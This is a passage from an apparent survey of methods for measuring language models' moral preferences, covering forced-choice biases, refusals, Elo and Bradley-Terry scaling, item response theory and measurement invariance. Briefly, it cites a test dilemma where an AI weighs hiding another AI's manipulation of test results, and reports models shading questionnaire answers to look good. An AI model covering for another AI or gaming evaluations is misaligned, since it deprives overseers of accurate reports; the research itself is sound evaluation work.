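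The second instrument is a set of paired two-way questions. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the rule-breaking course when a feature, such as first place in the list, is attached to that course, and p₋ the probability when the feature is attached to the other one. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

pull of the feature = p₊ − p₋.

For the model that picked A 80% of the time when A was listed first and 40% when it was listed second, the stance is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 in favour of A, and the effect of being listed first is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

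For yes/no questions, Huang asked whether the model approved and whether it opposed, each with "yes or no" and with "no or yes". A preference for the word "yes" and a preference for the first option push in the same direction when "yes" comes first, and in opposite directions when "no" does. Half the sum of the two pulls is therefore the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the pull towards "yes" was −0.91 with "yes" first, and Huang's components imply −0.49 with "no" first. The word effect is (−0.91 − 0.49) ÷ 2 = −0.70, a strong pull towards "no", and the position effect is (−0.91 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = −0.21, a weaker pull towards the second option.

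This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming. Huang therefore replaced the words with labels, as in "A for yes or B for no", and varied the question, the labels and the order independently. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming, whichever letter stands for it, "verdict attachment".

| Model | Total pull in the usual yes/no format | Position | Word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
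| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | about −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models in the table have large word and position effects but almost no verdict attachment. GPT-5.6 Luna looks nearly unbiased in the yes/no format but has a strong bias toward affirming when letters replace "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 5 shows a similar pattern, with verdict attachment of 0.26 to 0.32. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting have at least one effect whose 95% interval excludes zero.

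Luna's preference for affirming may depend on the particular pair of verbs used. Huang changed only one verb between the paired questions, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question instead, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero.

Reasoning before answering reduced some effects but not others. It moved the total yes/no pull towards zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will do it, since Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls at the low-effort setting.

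Huang also modelled why a bias appears on some dilemmas and not others:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) ÷ s), p₋ = σ((θ − m) ÷ s),

where σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), θ is the stance from the rating scales, m is how far the feature shifts the model, and s is how gradually its choices change with its stance. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a dilemma with a stance of 0, the model picks the rule-breaking course 73% of the time with the feature and 27% without it. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The same bias costs 46 points on the first dilemma and 4 on the second, so a test made of easy dilemmas can make a biased model look robust.

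The third instrument has no fixed answers. The model states its decision in its own words, and a separate model records the choice. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from the rating scales and 0.87 with those from the counterbalanced two-way questions. Counterbalanced forced choice can therefore recover much the same preferences as free text, even though single questions are unreliable.

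Huang, Lu and Cai found smaller wording effects with newer models and shorter stories. In yes/no answers, models judged an act wrong about 22 percentage points more often when the question was "Was it right?" than when it was "Was it wrong?", because they leaned towards "no". When choosing between lettered statements, they leaned slightly towards whichever term the question had used. Reversing the order of the statements doesn't correct for this, so the tester also has to ask the question both ways.

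Changing a question's wording can add to the inconsistency caused by changing the order of the options. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave models 1,730 dilemmas and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same choice in both orders 96.1% of the time. When they added two prompts that asked whether one action was better than the other, agreement across all four prompts was 82.7%. Some of this drop is inevitable, because four answers are less likely to all match than two.

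### The first token and the written reply

A program can score a reply by its first token or by everything the model wrote, and the two methods can give different results. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported that chat models' first-token probabilities did not match their written answers on opinion surveys. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers were generally more accurate than first-token choices on a factual test.

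Huang, Lu and Cai used a fixed rule to read the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply and Claude Sonnet 5 to read the whole sentence. The two readings disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions but on 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" A "yes" to "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" can mean "yes, I agree" or "yes, that's right, I don't agree". When stronger judges rechecked replies to negative questions where the readings disagreed, they agreed with the whole-sentence reading 93% to 96% of the time.

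The simplest remedy is to avoid negative questions and read the full reply. But answers written as free sentences can hide how close a decision was. Across repeated and reworded questions, these answers were unanimous for 81% of the combinations of story, model and language, compared with 49% for lettered choices. A tester who wants to detect weak preferences may therefore do better with lettered choices, provided the test includes both orders and both wordings.

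### When a model has no clear preference

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models pairs drawn from 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and justice, and asked which should take priority. Models could pick one value, or decline to choose by answering that the two were equally important or that it depended on the situation. They declined to choose in 48.2% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model.

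Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which each action supported different values. They used a rank correlation to compare the ranking of values from the abstract questions (stated preferences) with the ranking from the dilemmas (revealed preferences). The correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Abstract questions | Concrete dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
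|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher for many models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions, the correlation between the largest Llama 3.1 model's stated ranking and its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. They left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the increase suggests that many forced answers had added noise. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, too few decisions remained for a stable ranking. Giving each model its own stated ranking as instructions before the dilemmas often made its choices match that ranking less closely, and did so for every Claude model.

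Neutral answers can leave very few usable ones. Sixteen values make 240 ordered pairs, and five wordings of each pair make 1,200 questions. If 90% of the answers are neutral, only 120 decisions remain, or about 15 involving each value. If all the answers are neutral, the test produces no ranking.

The exact neutral rates also depend on the prompt. Mahajan and colleagues always listed the neutral answers third and fourth, so a preference for later options could have raised the rates. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* found a small effect of this kind on a different task. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it was listed first and about 95% of the time in the other positions. On 7.8% of questions, the model switched between an answer and "unknown" because of position alone.

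Researchers disagree about what a forced answer means when a model would otherwise be neutral. Some argue that it reveals a leaning that the model's cautious answers hide. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) calls forced choice essential because without it most models often replied that both options were possible. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which sources models favor when documents conflict. Adding a "can't be answered" option left the order of preference unchanged for 11 of 13 models.

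Mahajan and colleagues argue that forcing a choice can create a preference the model didn't have. An evenly divided model still has to pick an option, and the order or wording of the options may decide which. "It depends" can also be the best reply to an abstract question. For example, whether privacy matters more than security depends on whose privacy is at stake and how serious the threat is. A model forced to answer must assume those details or ignore them, and the tester can't tell which it did.

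Tests of social bias give mixed evidence on whether forcing a choice exaggerates a model's leanings. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose between options such as a male and a female job candidate, with and without the option "prefer not to answer". They conclude that this neutral option has little effect on the remaining choices. That holds on StereoSet, a set of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, where models seldom chose the neutral option and their leanings changed by less than 4 points in nine of ten cases. On BBQ, which includes questions that the given facts cannot settle, models chose the neutral option 80% to 99.7% of the time. In the few remaining answers, the leaning shrank by more than 5 points for nine of the ten models, in one case from 34.2 to 5.4. Estimates from so few answers are imprecise, but they suggest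 that the demand to choose produced some of the leaning on BBQ.

A forced answer is good evidence of a leaning only if it stays the same when the order, labels and wording change. Even then, it doesn't show that the leaning is strong. The Defining Issues Test (DIT), for example, allows "can't decide" for the verdict but not for the ranking, so a model that considers six items equally important must still put four of them in order. Running a test again with neutral options would show how often the model decides without being forced to.

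### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may also decline to answer, write something that the scoring program can't read, or reach its length limit before answering. Testers usually drop these replies, which is safe only if the missing answers would have resembled the rest. Suppose a model is given 100 prompts and chooses to keep a promise in 60, chooses to break it in 20, and gives no usable answer in the other 20. If testers drop the unusable replies, the model keeps the promise 75% of the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 60%, if all the missing answers would have been to break the promise, to 80%, if they would all have been to keep it. Reporting this range shows how much the result depends on the missing answers.

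Missing answers often follow a pattern. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Llama 2, a model from 2023, gave valid answers to 93% of trolley problems with no assigned character but only 11% when told to answer as a man. A comparison of these two conditions would rest on very different sets of answers. The rate of valid answers also varies by test. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports that eight models gave valid answers 92.3% of the time on one test but 71.9% on another, which asked them to set exchange rates between different outcomes.

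An apparent refusal may be a technical failure. Samway and colleagues found that many of the apparent refusals they examined were formatting errors, and that small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on the response rate. The tester can also be at fault. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a program initially recorded ratings from only 15.6% of 67,340 GPT-5 calls, although the researchers had saved all the raw replies. True refusals made up 0.24% of the calls. The recording errors affected the hypotheses the researchers registered for their next study.

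Repeating a prompt until the model answers reduces missing data but can introduce another bias. If a model refuses more often when it is about to recommend breaking a promise, the answers it eventually gives will over-represent keeping it. *GYROval* excludes refusals, then checks its results by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that item. This check assumes that the missing answers match the majority, so it can't rule out that the results would change if they didn't.

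In Huang's data, changing a model's reasoning setting was enough to change how often it refused. Two of the 20 dilemmas concerned a vet, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 rating questions about them in two of its reasoning settings. With a fixed budget for reasoning, it refused none. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main comparison for every model so that differences in refusals would not affect the scores.

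## Putting different models on one scale

A ranking does not show how much weight a model gives each consideration. If one model gives care, fairness and loyalty weights of 9, 8 and 7, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, both get rank scores of 2 for care, 1 for fairness and 0 for loyalty.

These scores are ipsative (they always add up to the same total), so they show only how a model orders its own priorities. To find out whether one model values fairness more than another does, a tester needs to place both on the same scale.

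### What a constant total does to the scores

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) describe the consequences for personality tests in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, and the same arithmetic applies to moral tests. They cite the example of scientists whose scores for theoretical interests are so high that their scores for aesthetic interests have to be low, even though they may enjoy art as much as anyone else.

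A constant total also produces negative correlations. Suppose a test has k scores, each with variance v across respondents, and the average covariance between two scores is c. The total is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero:

k·v + k(k − 1)·c = 0.

This gives c = −v ÷ (k − 1), so the average correlation is −1 ÷ (k − 1). That is −0.5 for three scores, −0.07 for 16 and −0.03 for 30, whatever the respondents value. Even if models that value care highly also value fairness and loyalty highly, their three ipsative scores will have an average correlation of −0.5.

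The three schema scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) work this way. In Han and Chua's results, ChatGPT 5's P-score is 6.2 points higher than Claude 4.1's and its maintaining norms score is 1.4 points higher, so its personal interest score has to be 7.6 points lower. Reporting that ChatGPT 5 is both more principled and less self-interested therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

Correlations with outside measures have a similar problem. The covariances of all the scores with any outside measure must add up to zero, so if one is positive, at least one other must be negative. For example, if models with higher P-scores are more honest on another test, at least one of the other two schema scores must tend to fall as honesty rises.

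Testers can still use ipsative scores to compare priorities within a model, such as care and fairness. They can also compare the order of priorities across models, for example by checking whether care comes before privacy in one model and after it in another. The scores don't support the claim that one model cares more than another.

Adding more scales reduces the problem. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite studies of questionnaires with 30 or more traits, in which people's order on each ipsative scale largely matched their order on an ordinary one. This works when the traits are fairly independent, because few people are then high or low on nearly all of them. But the DIT has only three scales, and language models may not meet the independence condition, since developers train them to respect many good values at once.

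### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a number, called its strength, and estimates the strengths from many choices between pairs. If option A has strength a and option B has strength b,

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

Fitting strengths to a model's choices recovers the size of the gaps between its priorities. A model with strengths of 9 for care, 8 for fairness and 7 for a third value chooses care over fairness 73% of the time. A model with strengths of 9, 5 and 1 does so 98% of the time, although both rank the values in the same order. The choices don't reveal the overall level of the strengths, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as 9, 8 and 7, so no number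 of choices among these three values would distinguish the two models.

Only differences between strengths matter, so the tester has to pick a zero point, usually by setting one option's strength or the average strength to 0. Any zero point works within a single model, but comparing models assumes that the option at zero has the same value in both. Suppose privacy is the zero point, and care scores +1 in one model and −1 in another. The first model may value care more, or it may value privacy less.

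The unit of the scale comes from how consistently a model chooses. If a model picks care over fairness every time, the estimated gap between them is infinite, because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%. This is a practical problem at temperature 0, where repeated answers rarely vary. Testers can add variation by using many dilemmas or wordings, but a large gap then means that care wins in most cases, not necessarily that it matters a great deal in each one.

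The Bradley-Terry model assumes that an option has the same strength against every rival and in every dilemma, that one choice doesn't influence the next, and that an option's position has no effect or balances out. It also implies transitivity. These assumptions lead to predictions that a tester can check. If an AI model picks care over fairness 73% of the time and fairness over loyalty 73% of the time, it should pick care over loyalty 88% of the time. If it picks care only 60% of the time, a single strength per value doesn't describe its choices.

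*Discerning What Matters* puts models on one scale by having people compare the models' own answers to moral questions. The researchers asked 590 people to compare pairs of answers from six models and from people without philosophical training, and set the strength of the human answers to zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying what was morally relevant, so judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The researchers had picked the best of four to six human responses to each question, so zero doesn't represent an average person. The scale measures how good an answer seems to the judges rather than what the model values, and judges can't compare two models' concern for care in the same way.

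### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess and use nearly the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, but update the numbers after every contest. *Every Act Has Its Price* applies them to ten models that were current in mid-2026. The researchers collected 229 descriptions of people's acts, mostly good or bad, and each model repeatedly chose which of two people to save. Every description starts with a rating of 1,000. When description A meets description B, the expected result for A and its new rating are

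p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)),

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − p),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If two descriptions with ratings of 1,000 meet, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. A gap of 174 points corresponds to a difference of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, or a 73% chance of winning.

The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1,000 for every model. Elo ratings are therefore ipsative too. The table gives the average rating of the descriptions for each moral foundation.

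| Foundation | Descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 63 | 1005.3 | 986.2 | 994.9 |
| Fairness | 53 | 994.6 | 1001.6 | 1005.2 |
| Loyalty | 36 | 999.8 | 1014.1 | 1005.4 |
| Authority | 41 | 1028.3 | 1019.6 | 1021.5 |
| Sanctity | 36 | 966.6 | 985.3 | 971.4 |
| Average, weighted by number of descriptions | 229 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating for care is 19 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This means care stands higher among Claude's priorities than among Gemini's, not that Claude gives care more weight overall.

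The order of the foundations also depends on the descriptions, because a foundation will rate higher if more of its descriptions show virtuous acts or mild offences. Authority came first in eight of the ten models and sanctity last in all ten, but the average gap between them is a modest 47 points, which gives an authority description about a 57% chance of beating a sanctity one.

The collection includes some morally neutral acts, and a tester could use these as a common zero point. This assumes that all ten models value a neutral act equally, which is easier to defend than assuming they value fairness equally. The units could still differ if some models chose less consistently than others.

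*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses Elo ratings, but to rank 16 values directly, based on models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas written for AI systems. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a second AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting down the second AI would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each action with the values that support it. If a model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the values that support hiding it.

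All the flagship models in the 2025 tests ranked privacy first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 put care in their top three, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 10th and 11th. In one dilemma, a student's essay contains a hidden plea for help about problems at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude only graded the essay. The rankings show that the models' priorities differ, but not how much weight each model gives to care. GPT-4.1 may give care a lot of weight and nine other values even more.

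Chiu and colleagues then compared the ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour on which a higher score means a safer model. Six values had statistically significant correlations:

- positive: privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40)
- negative: sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48)

Chiu and colleagues conclude that even innocuous values such as care can help to predict risky behaviour. However, if the ratings have a constant total, as standard Elo ratings do, their covariances with HarmBench must add up to zero, so if some values appear to make models safer, others must appear to make them riskier. The rank correlations in the paper need not add up to exactly zero, but care could have a negative correlation just because safer models give more weight to privacy. The ratings can still be useful for prediction, but they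 are weak evidence that caring more makes a model less safe.

Ranking values this way also assumes that the labelled values determined the model's choice. An action can have several labels, and a model may choose it for a reason that none of them covers. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and mostly agreed that the values supported the actions, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, but their ratings don't show which value, if any, led to the model's choice.

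The order of the actions may also cause error. In the prompt, Action 1 always means doing what the dilemma proposes and Action 2 means not doing it, so a model that tends to pick the first option would raise the ratings of values that favour acting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reuses the dilemmas but shuffles the two actions. It also calculates the ratings repeatedly from random resamples of the choices, which makes the ratings depend less on the order of the contests.

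### Thurstonian item response theory

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare two options by the value, or utility, that each has for them, and choose the higher. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate a person's position on an unobserved trait from answers to individual items. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, combined the two ideas. In their model, the utility of statement i for a respondent is

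uᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢθ₁ + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is the statement's average appeal, θ₁ is the respondent's position on the trait that the statement measures, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and εᵢ is whatever else affects the respondent's view of it. If statement j measures a second trait, θ₂, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ + λᵢθ₁ − λⱼθ₂) ÷ s),

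where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and s is the combined standard deviation of εᵢ and εⱼ. The term μᵢ − μⱼ accounts for one statement simply sounding better to everyone, so the respondent gets no credit on the trait for preferring it.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this model can recover overall levels if the statements have suitable loadings. Suppose the weights are trait scores, with 9, 8 and 7 for the first AI model and 3, 2 and 1 for the second. If a care statement and a fairness statement both have a loading of 1, their utilities differ by 9 − 8 = 1 for the first AI model and 3 − 2 = 1 for the second, ignoring average appeal. If the fairness statement instead expresses indifference to fairness and has a loading of −1, the differences are 9 + 8 = 17 and 3 + 2 = 5, so the first AI model should prefer the care statement more strongly. Loadings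 of different sizes also help. If the fairness statement has a loading of 0.5, the differences are 9 − 4 = 5 and 3 − 1 = 2.

The usual version of this model assumes that each statement measures only one trait, that utilities follow a normal distribution, and that a statement's appeal and loading are the same for every respondent. To anchor the scale, researchers usually set the average trait score to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in the group they analyse, so an AI model with a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that group's average. If the researchers add ten models with low scores, the same answers will produce a higher score.

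Brown tested the approach with simulations and real participants in *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, and concluded that the estimates reproduce people's traits well when the questionnaire meets certain design guidelines. Existing DIT answers could supply some of the data for this analysis. Ranking the top four of 12 items settles the order of 38 of the 66 possible pairs, 6 within the top four and 32 between the top four and the rest. But the DIT-2 has 60 items, and a study with four models, like Han and Chua's, has far too few respondents to estimate 60 loadings.

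### Matched pairs in a personality test

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji used a Thurstonian model to test whether carefully matched pairs reduce socially desirable responding. Their test measures personality rather than morality, covering the "Big Five" traits of agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness.

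The researchers tested nine models in December 2025, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played the same 50 characters. They had drawn the characters' trait scores at random and turned them into short descriptions, so the researchers knew the true profile behind each set of answers.

To build the pairs, the researchers started with 98 personality statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable it is in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers checked this method on 100 adjectives, where each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. A program then selected 30 pairs of statements that measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most. One pair is "Respect others" and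 "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9. Another is "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

The models rated the 60 statements one at a time for accuracy, from 1 to 7, and also compared the statements in each pair on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The middle of this scale was "about the same", so the paired format didn't strictly force a choice. The models answered in each format twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

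For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues calculated

d = average change in score ÷ standard deviation of the changes across characters,

where a positive change is one in the desirable direction. If the instruction to make a good impression raised scores by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, d would be 1.5.

| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
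| Statistically significant effects (9 models × 5 traits) | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Recovery of the characters' true profiles | Often better | Lower, but correlations mostly 0.50 or above |

With ratings, every model could make its characters look better on every trait. Matched pairs greatly reduced this, although the effect was still noticeable in some models.

The reduction came with poorer recovery of the true trait scores, which Okada and colleagues measured by correlating them with the estimated scores under the honest instruction. They treat a correlation of 0.50 as acceptable, but at that level the estimates account for only a quarter of the variation in the true scores. They recommend ratings for recovering a character's profile under honest conditions, and matched pairs when the situation encourages answers that make a good impression.

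The difference in length makes both results harder to interpret. The matched pairs produced half as many responses, so part of the loss in recovery may come from having less data. Less data also makes each score noisier, which increases the standard deviation in the formula for d and makes the effect of the instruction look smaller.

How the statements are paired also limits what the test can detect. The researchers required at least 40% of the pairs to combine a statement indicating a high score on its trait with one indicating a low score. In the published list, all 12 such pairs involve neuroticism, the one trait on which a low score is desirable, so every pair contains either two desirable statements or two undesirable ones. If a model exaggerates all five traits equally, the appeal of both statements changes by a similar amount and the comparison between them hardly changes. This makes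 the test resistant to faking, but also makes it hard to tell a character who is admirable in every respect from one who is admirable in none. Only differences in the size of the loadings help to separate them.

### Matching moral considerations

A model trained to produce answers that people like may rank principled DIT items first because they look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions as they saw more items, even though nobody had told them to fake their answers. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. A DIT story presents 12 items together, and a current model can probably recognise the story as a moral test.

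A tester could look for this by giving the DIT under the two instructions that Okada and colleagues used. If a model's P-score rose when it was told to make a good impression, the tester would know that the model can identify the impressive items and had not already been choosing all of them. If the score didn't change, the model might be resisting the instruction, or it might already have been trying to make a good impression.

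Matching would go further, because it would remove the difference in appeal between the items. It would require several steps:

- People would have to rate how good an impression each item makes in the context of its story. They would need to do this separately for each culture, because Okada and colleagues warn that judgements of desirability vary between cultures.
- Each post-conventional item would need an equally attractive partner from a lower stage. In the Heinz story, a question about the right to life might go with one about what a loving husband would do.
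- The two items would need similar length and vocabulary, so that a model couldn't pick the principled one by its style.

The DIT would probably need many more items. Okada and colleagues selected 30 pairs from 98 statements and could combine statements from any two traits. A DIT story has only 12 items, of which three or four are post-conventional, and both items in a pair have to fit the same story.

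Matching considerations on desirability also creates a problem that personality tests mostly avoid. Being respectful and being calm can be equally desirable because neither is the correct answer. But a moral consideration may make a good impression because it is a good reason. Suppose people rate the desirability of "his wife will die without the drug" at 9 and "he might go to prison" at 4. To match them, a test author would have to make the first consideration less compelling or the second more so. A model that ranked considerations by their strength as reasons would then have little basis for choosing between them, and its score could look like that of a model answering at random.

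A tester could ask raters how good someone would look for raising each consideration, and then how much it should count in the decision. To try to separate these two qualities, the tester could match items on the first rating and let the second vary. This would work only if the two ratings differed for enough items, and people may struggle to admire a consideration they think should carry little weight.

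The tester could also keep the items the same and change the audience, telling the model in one run that its reader admires obedience to the law and in another that its reader admires individual rights. If the ranking changed with the reader, this would show that the model adjusts its priorities to please. An unchanged ranking would be some evidence against this, at least for those two readers.

### Whether the items work alike in every model

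Even a perfectly matched test can't place two models on the same scale if its items work differently in each. Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, uses a definition by the statistician William Meredith:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where X is the answer, θ is the trait and g is the group the respondent belongs to. The equation means that respondents with the same trait score have the same distribution of answers, whatever their group. On a moral test, two models that give fairness the same weight should be equally likely to choose any particular fairness item.

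Suppose one model takes "whether the community's laws should be upheld" to be about obeying authority, while another takes it to be about protecting the weak from the strong. If the second model ranks the item higher, it will get a higher score for concern with maintaining norms. But the two models may have the same priorities and differ only in how they read the item.

*Position* also describes weaker forms of invariance. One of these, metric invariance, requires only that items have the same loadings in each group, so their average appeal can differ. A tester could then study whether care and fairness are related in the same way in two models, but a difference between the models' average scores could still come from the items.

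Invariance between models and people often fails on questionnaires that use ratings. *GYROval* summarises work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 models and compared the results with human samples of about 21,000 and 1,500. In people, scores on normal statements, such as "I am tidy", correlated negatively with scores on reversed ones, such as "I am messy" (−0.69 to −0.82). In models, the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81). Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Most of the difference between two models on such a questionnaire could therefore reflect response bias rather than the traits it is meant to measure.

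Forced choice prevents models from agreeing with every item, but it doesn't ensure that the items measure the same trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models took a Big Five questionnaire. The models had a strong tendency to agree, and their answers didn't group the items into five traits as human answers do. In some cases the scales still had good internal consistency, so a high Cronbach's alpha is not evidence of invariance.

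Okada and colleagues assumed invariance across their nine models instead of testing it. They fitted one set of loadings and thresholds to all the models' answers together. For the matched pairs, they estimated 240 of these values from 900 questionnaires. They could have tested invariance by estimating the values separately for each model, but each model had completed only 100 questionnaires. The DIT studies of language models also apply the human scoring key to every model without testing invariance.

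Testing it for models' own moral priorities would be even harder. Researchers usually establish how items relate to a trait by comparing many people who differ on it. A language model is in effect one respondent, so running it 500 times shows how much its answers vary but doesn't replace 500 different respondents. Okada and colleagues addressed this problem by assigning characters to models, but their results describe how models play those characters, and a model might interpret an item differently when it answers for itself.

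Adding more models helps only so much, because many of them are alike. *Every Act Has Its Price* also asked its ten models to compare people described by two acts each. For the 160 combinations, the average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.94, even though the models came from nine companies. Ratings this similar provide little variation for estimating loadings. Models can also be directly related. Chiu and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 12B has priorities like those of the older Gemma 2 27B because Google may have used the older model to train it.

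When two models differ on an item, a tester may not be able to tell why from their choices alone. If one model ranks a fairness item far lower than the other fairness items, it may have understood the item differently or hold a specific view about that case. The tester would need other evidence, such as the model's explanation of the item or its answers to reworded versions.

Some researchers, including the political scientist Christian Welzel, think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* measures models with Welzel's index of "emancipative values". Sokolov found that even among people, only one component of the index is invariant across countries. Testers who insisted on strict invariance would have to give up many familiar comparisons between human populations as well as those between models.

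A tester can avoid part of the problem by comparing models on single choices. For example, one model may put the right to life above the law in the Heinz story while another does the reverse. Unlike a claim that one model is more principled than another, this comparison doesn't depend on loadings or on adding different items together.

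## Whether scores hold when the test is repeated or reworded

A model's scores on a moral reasoning test may differ between runs by chance, because the tester changed the test, or because the provider changed the model, and how to interpret the difference depends on which of these happened.

| What changes between the two tests | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model's choices vary by chance, so one run is a poor estimate of its average |
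| The wording | The score depends partly on phrasing, so an equally good version of the test would give a different result |
| A detail with no moral importance, such as a name | The detail affects the model's choice, or the tester was wrong to think it didn't matter |
| The language | The translation changed the story, the model is weaker in that language, or it is adapting to the speakers' norms |
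| The version of the model | The old score no longer describes the model |

A good test should detect differences between versions of a model. In Han and Chua's study, Claude 4.1's average P-score was about five points below Claude 4's. But a provider can update a model without renaming it, and a tester who doesn't know about the update may blame the test for the change in scores.

### Repeating the same prompt

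*GYROval* tested 20 models on 224 scenarios at temperature 0, repeating each scenario 30 times for most models and 50 times for three. The least consistent model gave the same answer to a scenario in 91.7% of runs, and the median model did so in about 99.5%. Each model produced more than 6,000 usable answers, but these typically held only as much information as 227 independent answers, or about one per scenario.

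High agreement between identical prompts is weak evidence that a score is sound, because a deterministic model repeats its errors. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested models released in 2023 and 2024 by rerunning an experiment by Takemoto, which used the same kind of self-driving car dilemma as Samway and colleagues. Their results for Llama 2 were virtually identical to Takemoto's. The model again seemed to prefer saving larger groups, men and people who were breaking the law. But in Takemoto's data, the option called "Case 1" saved the larger group about three-quarters of the time, and most other features were unbalanced too. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's valid answers were "(B)", and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. The original result therefore came largely from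 the labels and the unbalanced data.

A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new wordings than from extra runs. If the tester uses w wordings and runs each one r times, the variance of the average score is

V(wording) ÷ w + V(run) ÷ (w × r),

where V(wording) is the variance between wordings and V(run) is the variance between runs of the same wording. Suppose these are 100 and 4. Ten runs of one wording give a variance of 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, or a standard deviation of about 10 points. One run of each of ten wordings gives 10 + 0.4 = 10.4, or a standard deviation of about 3. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

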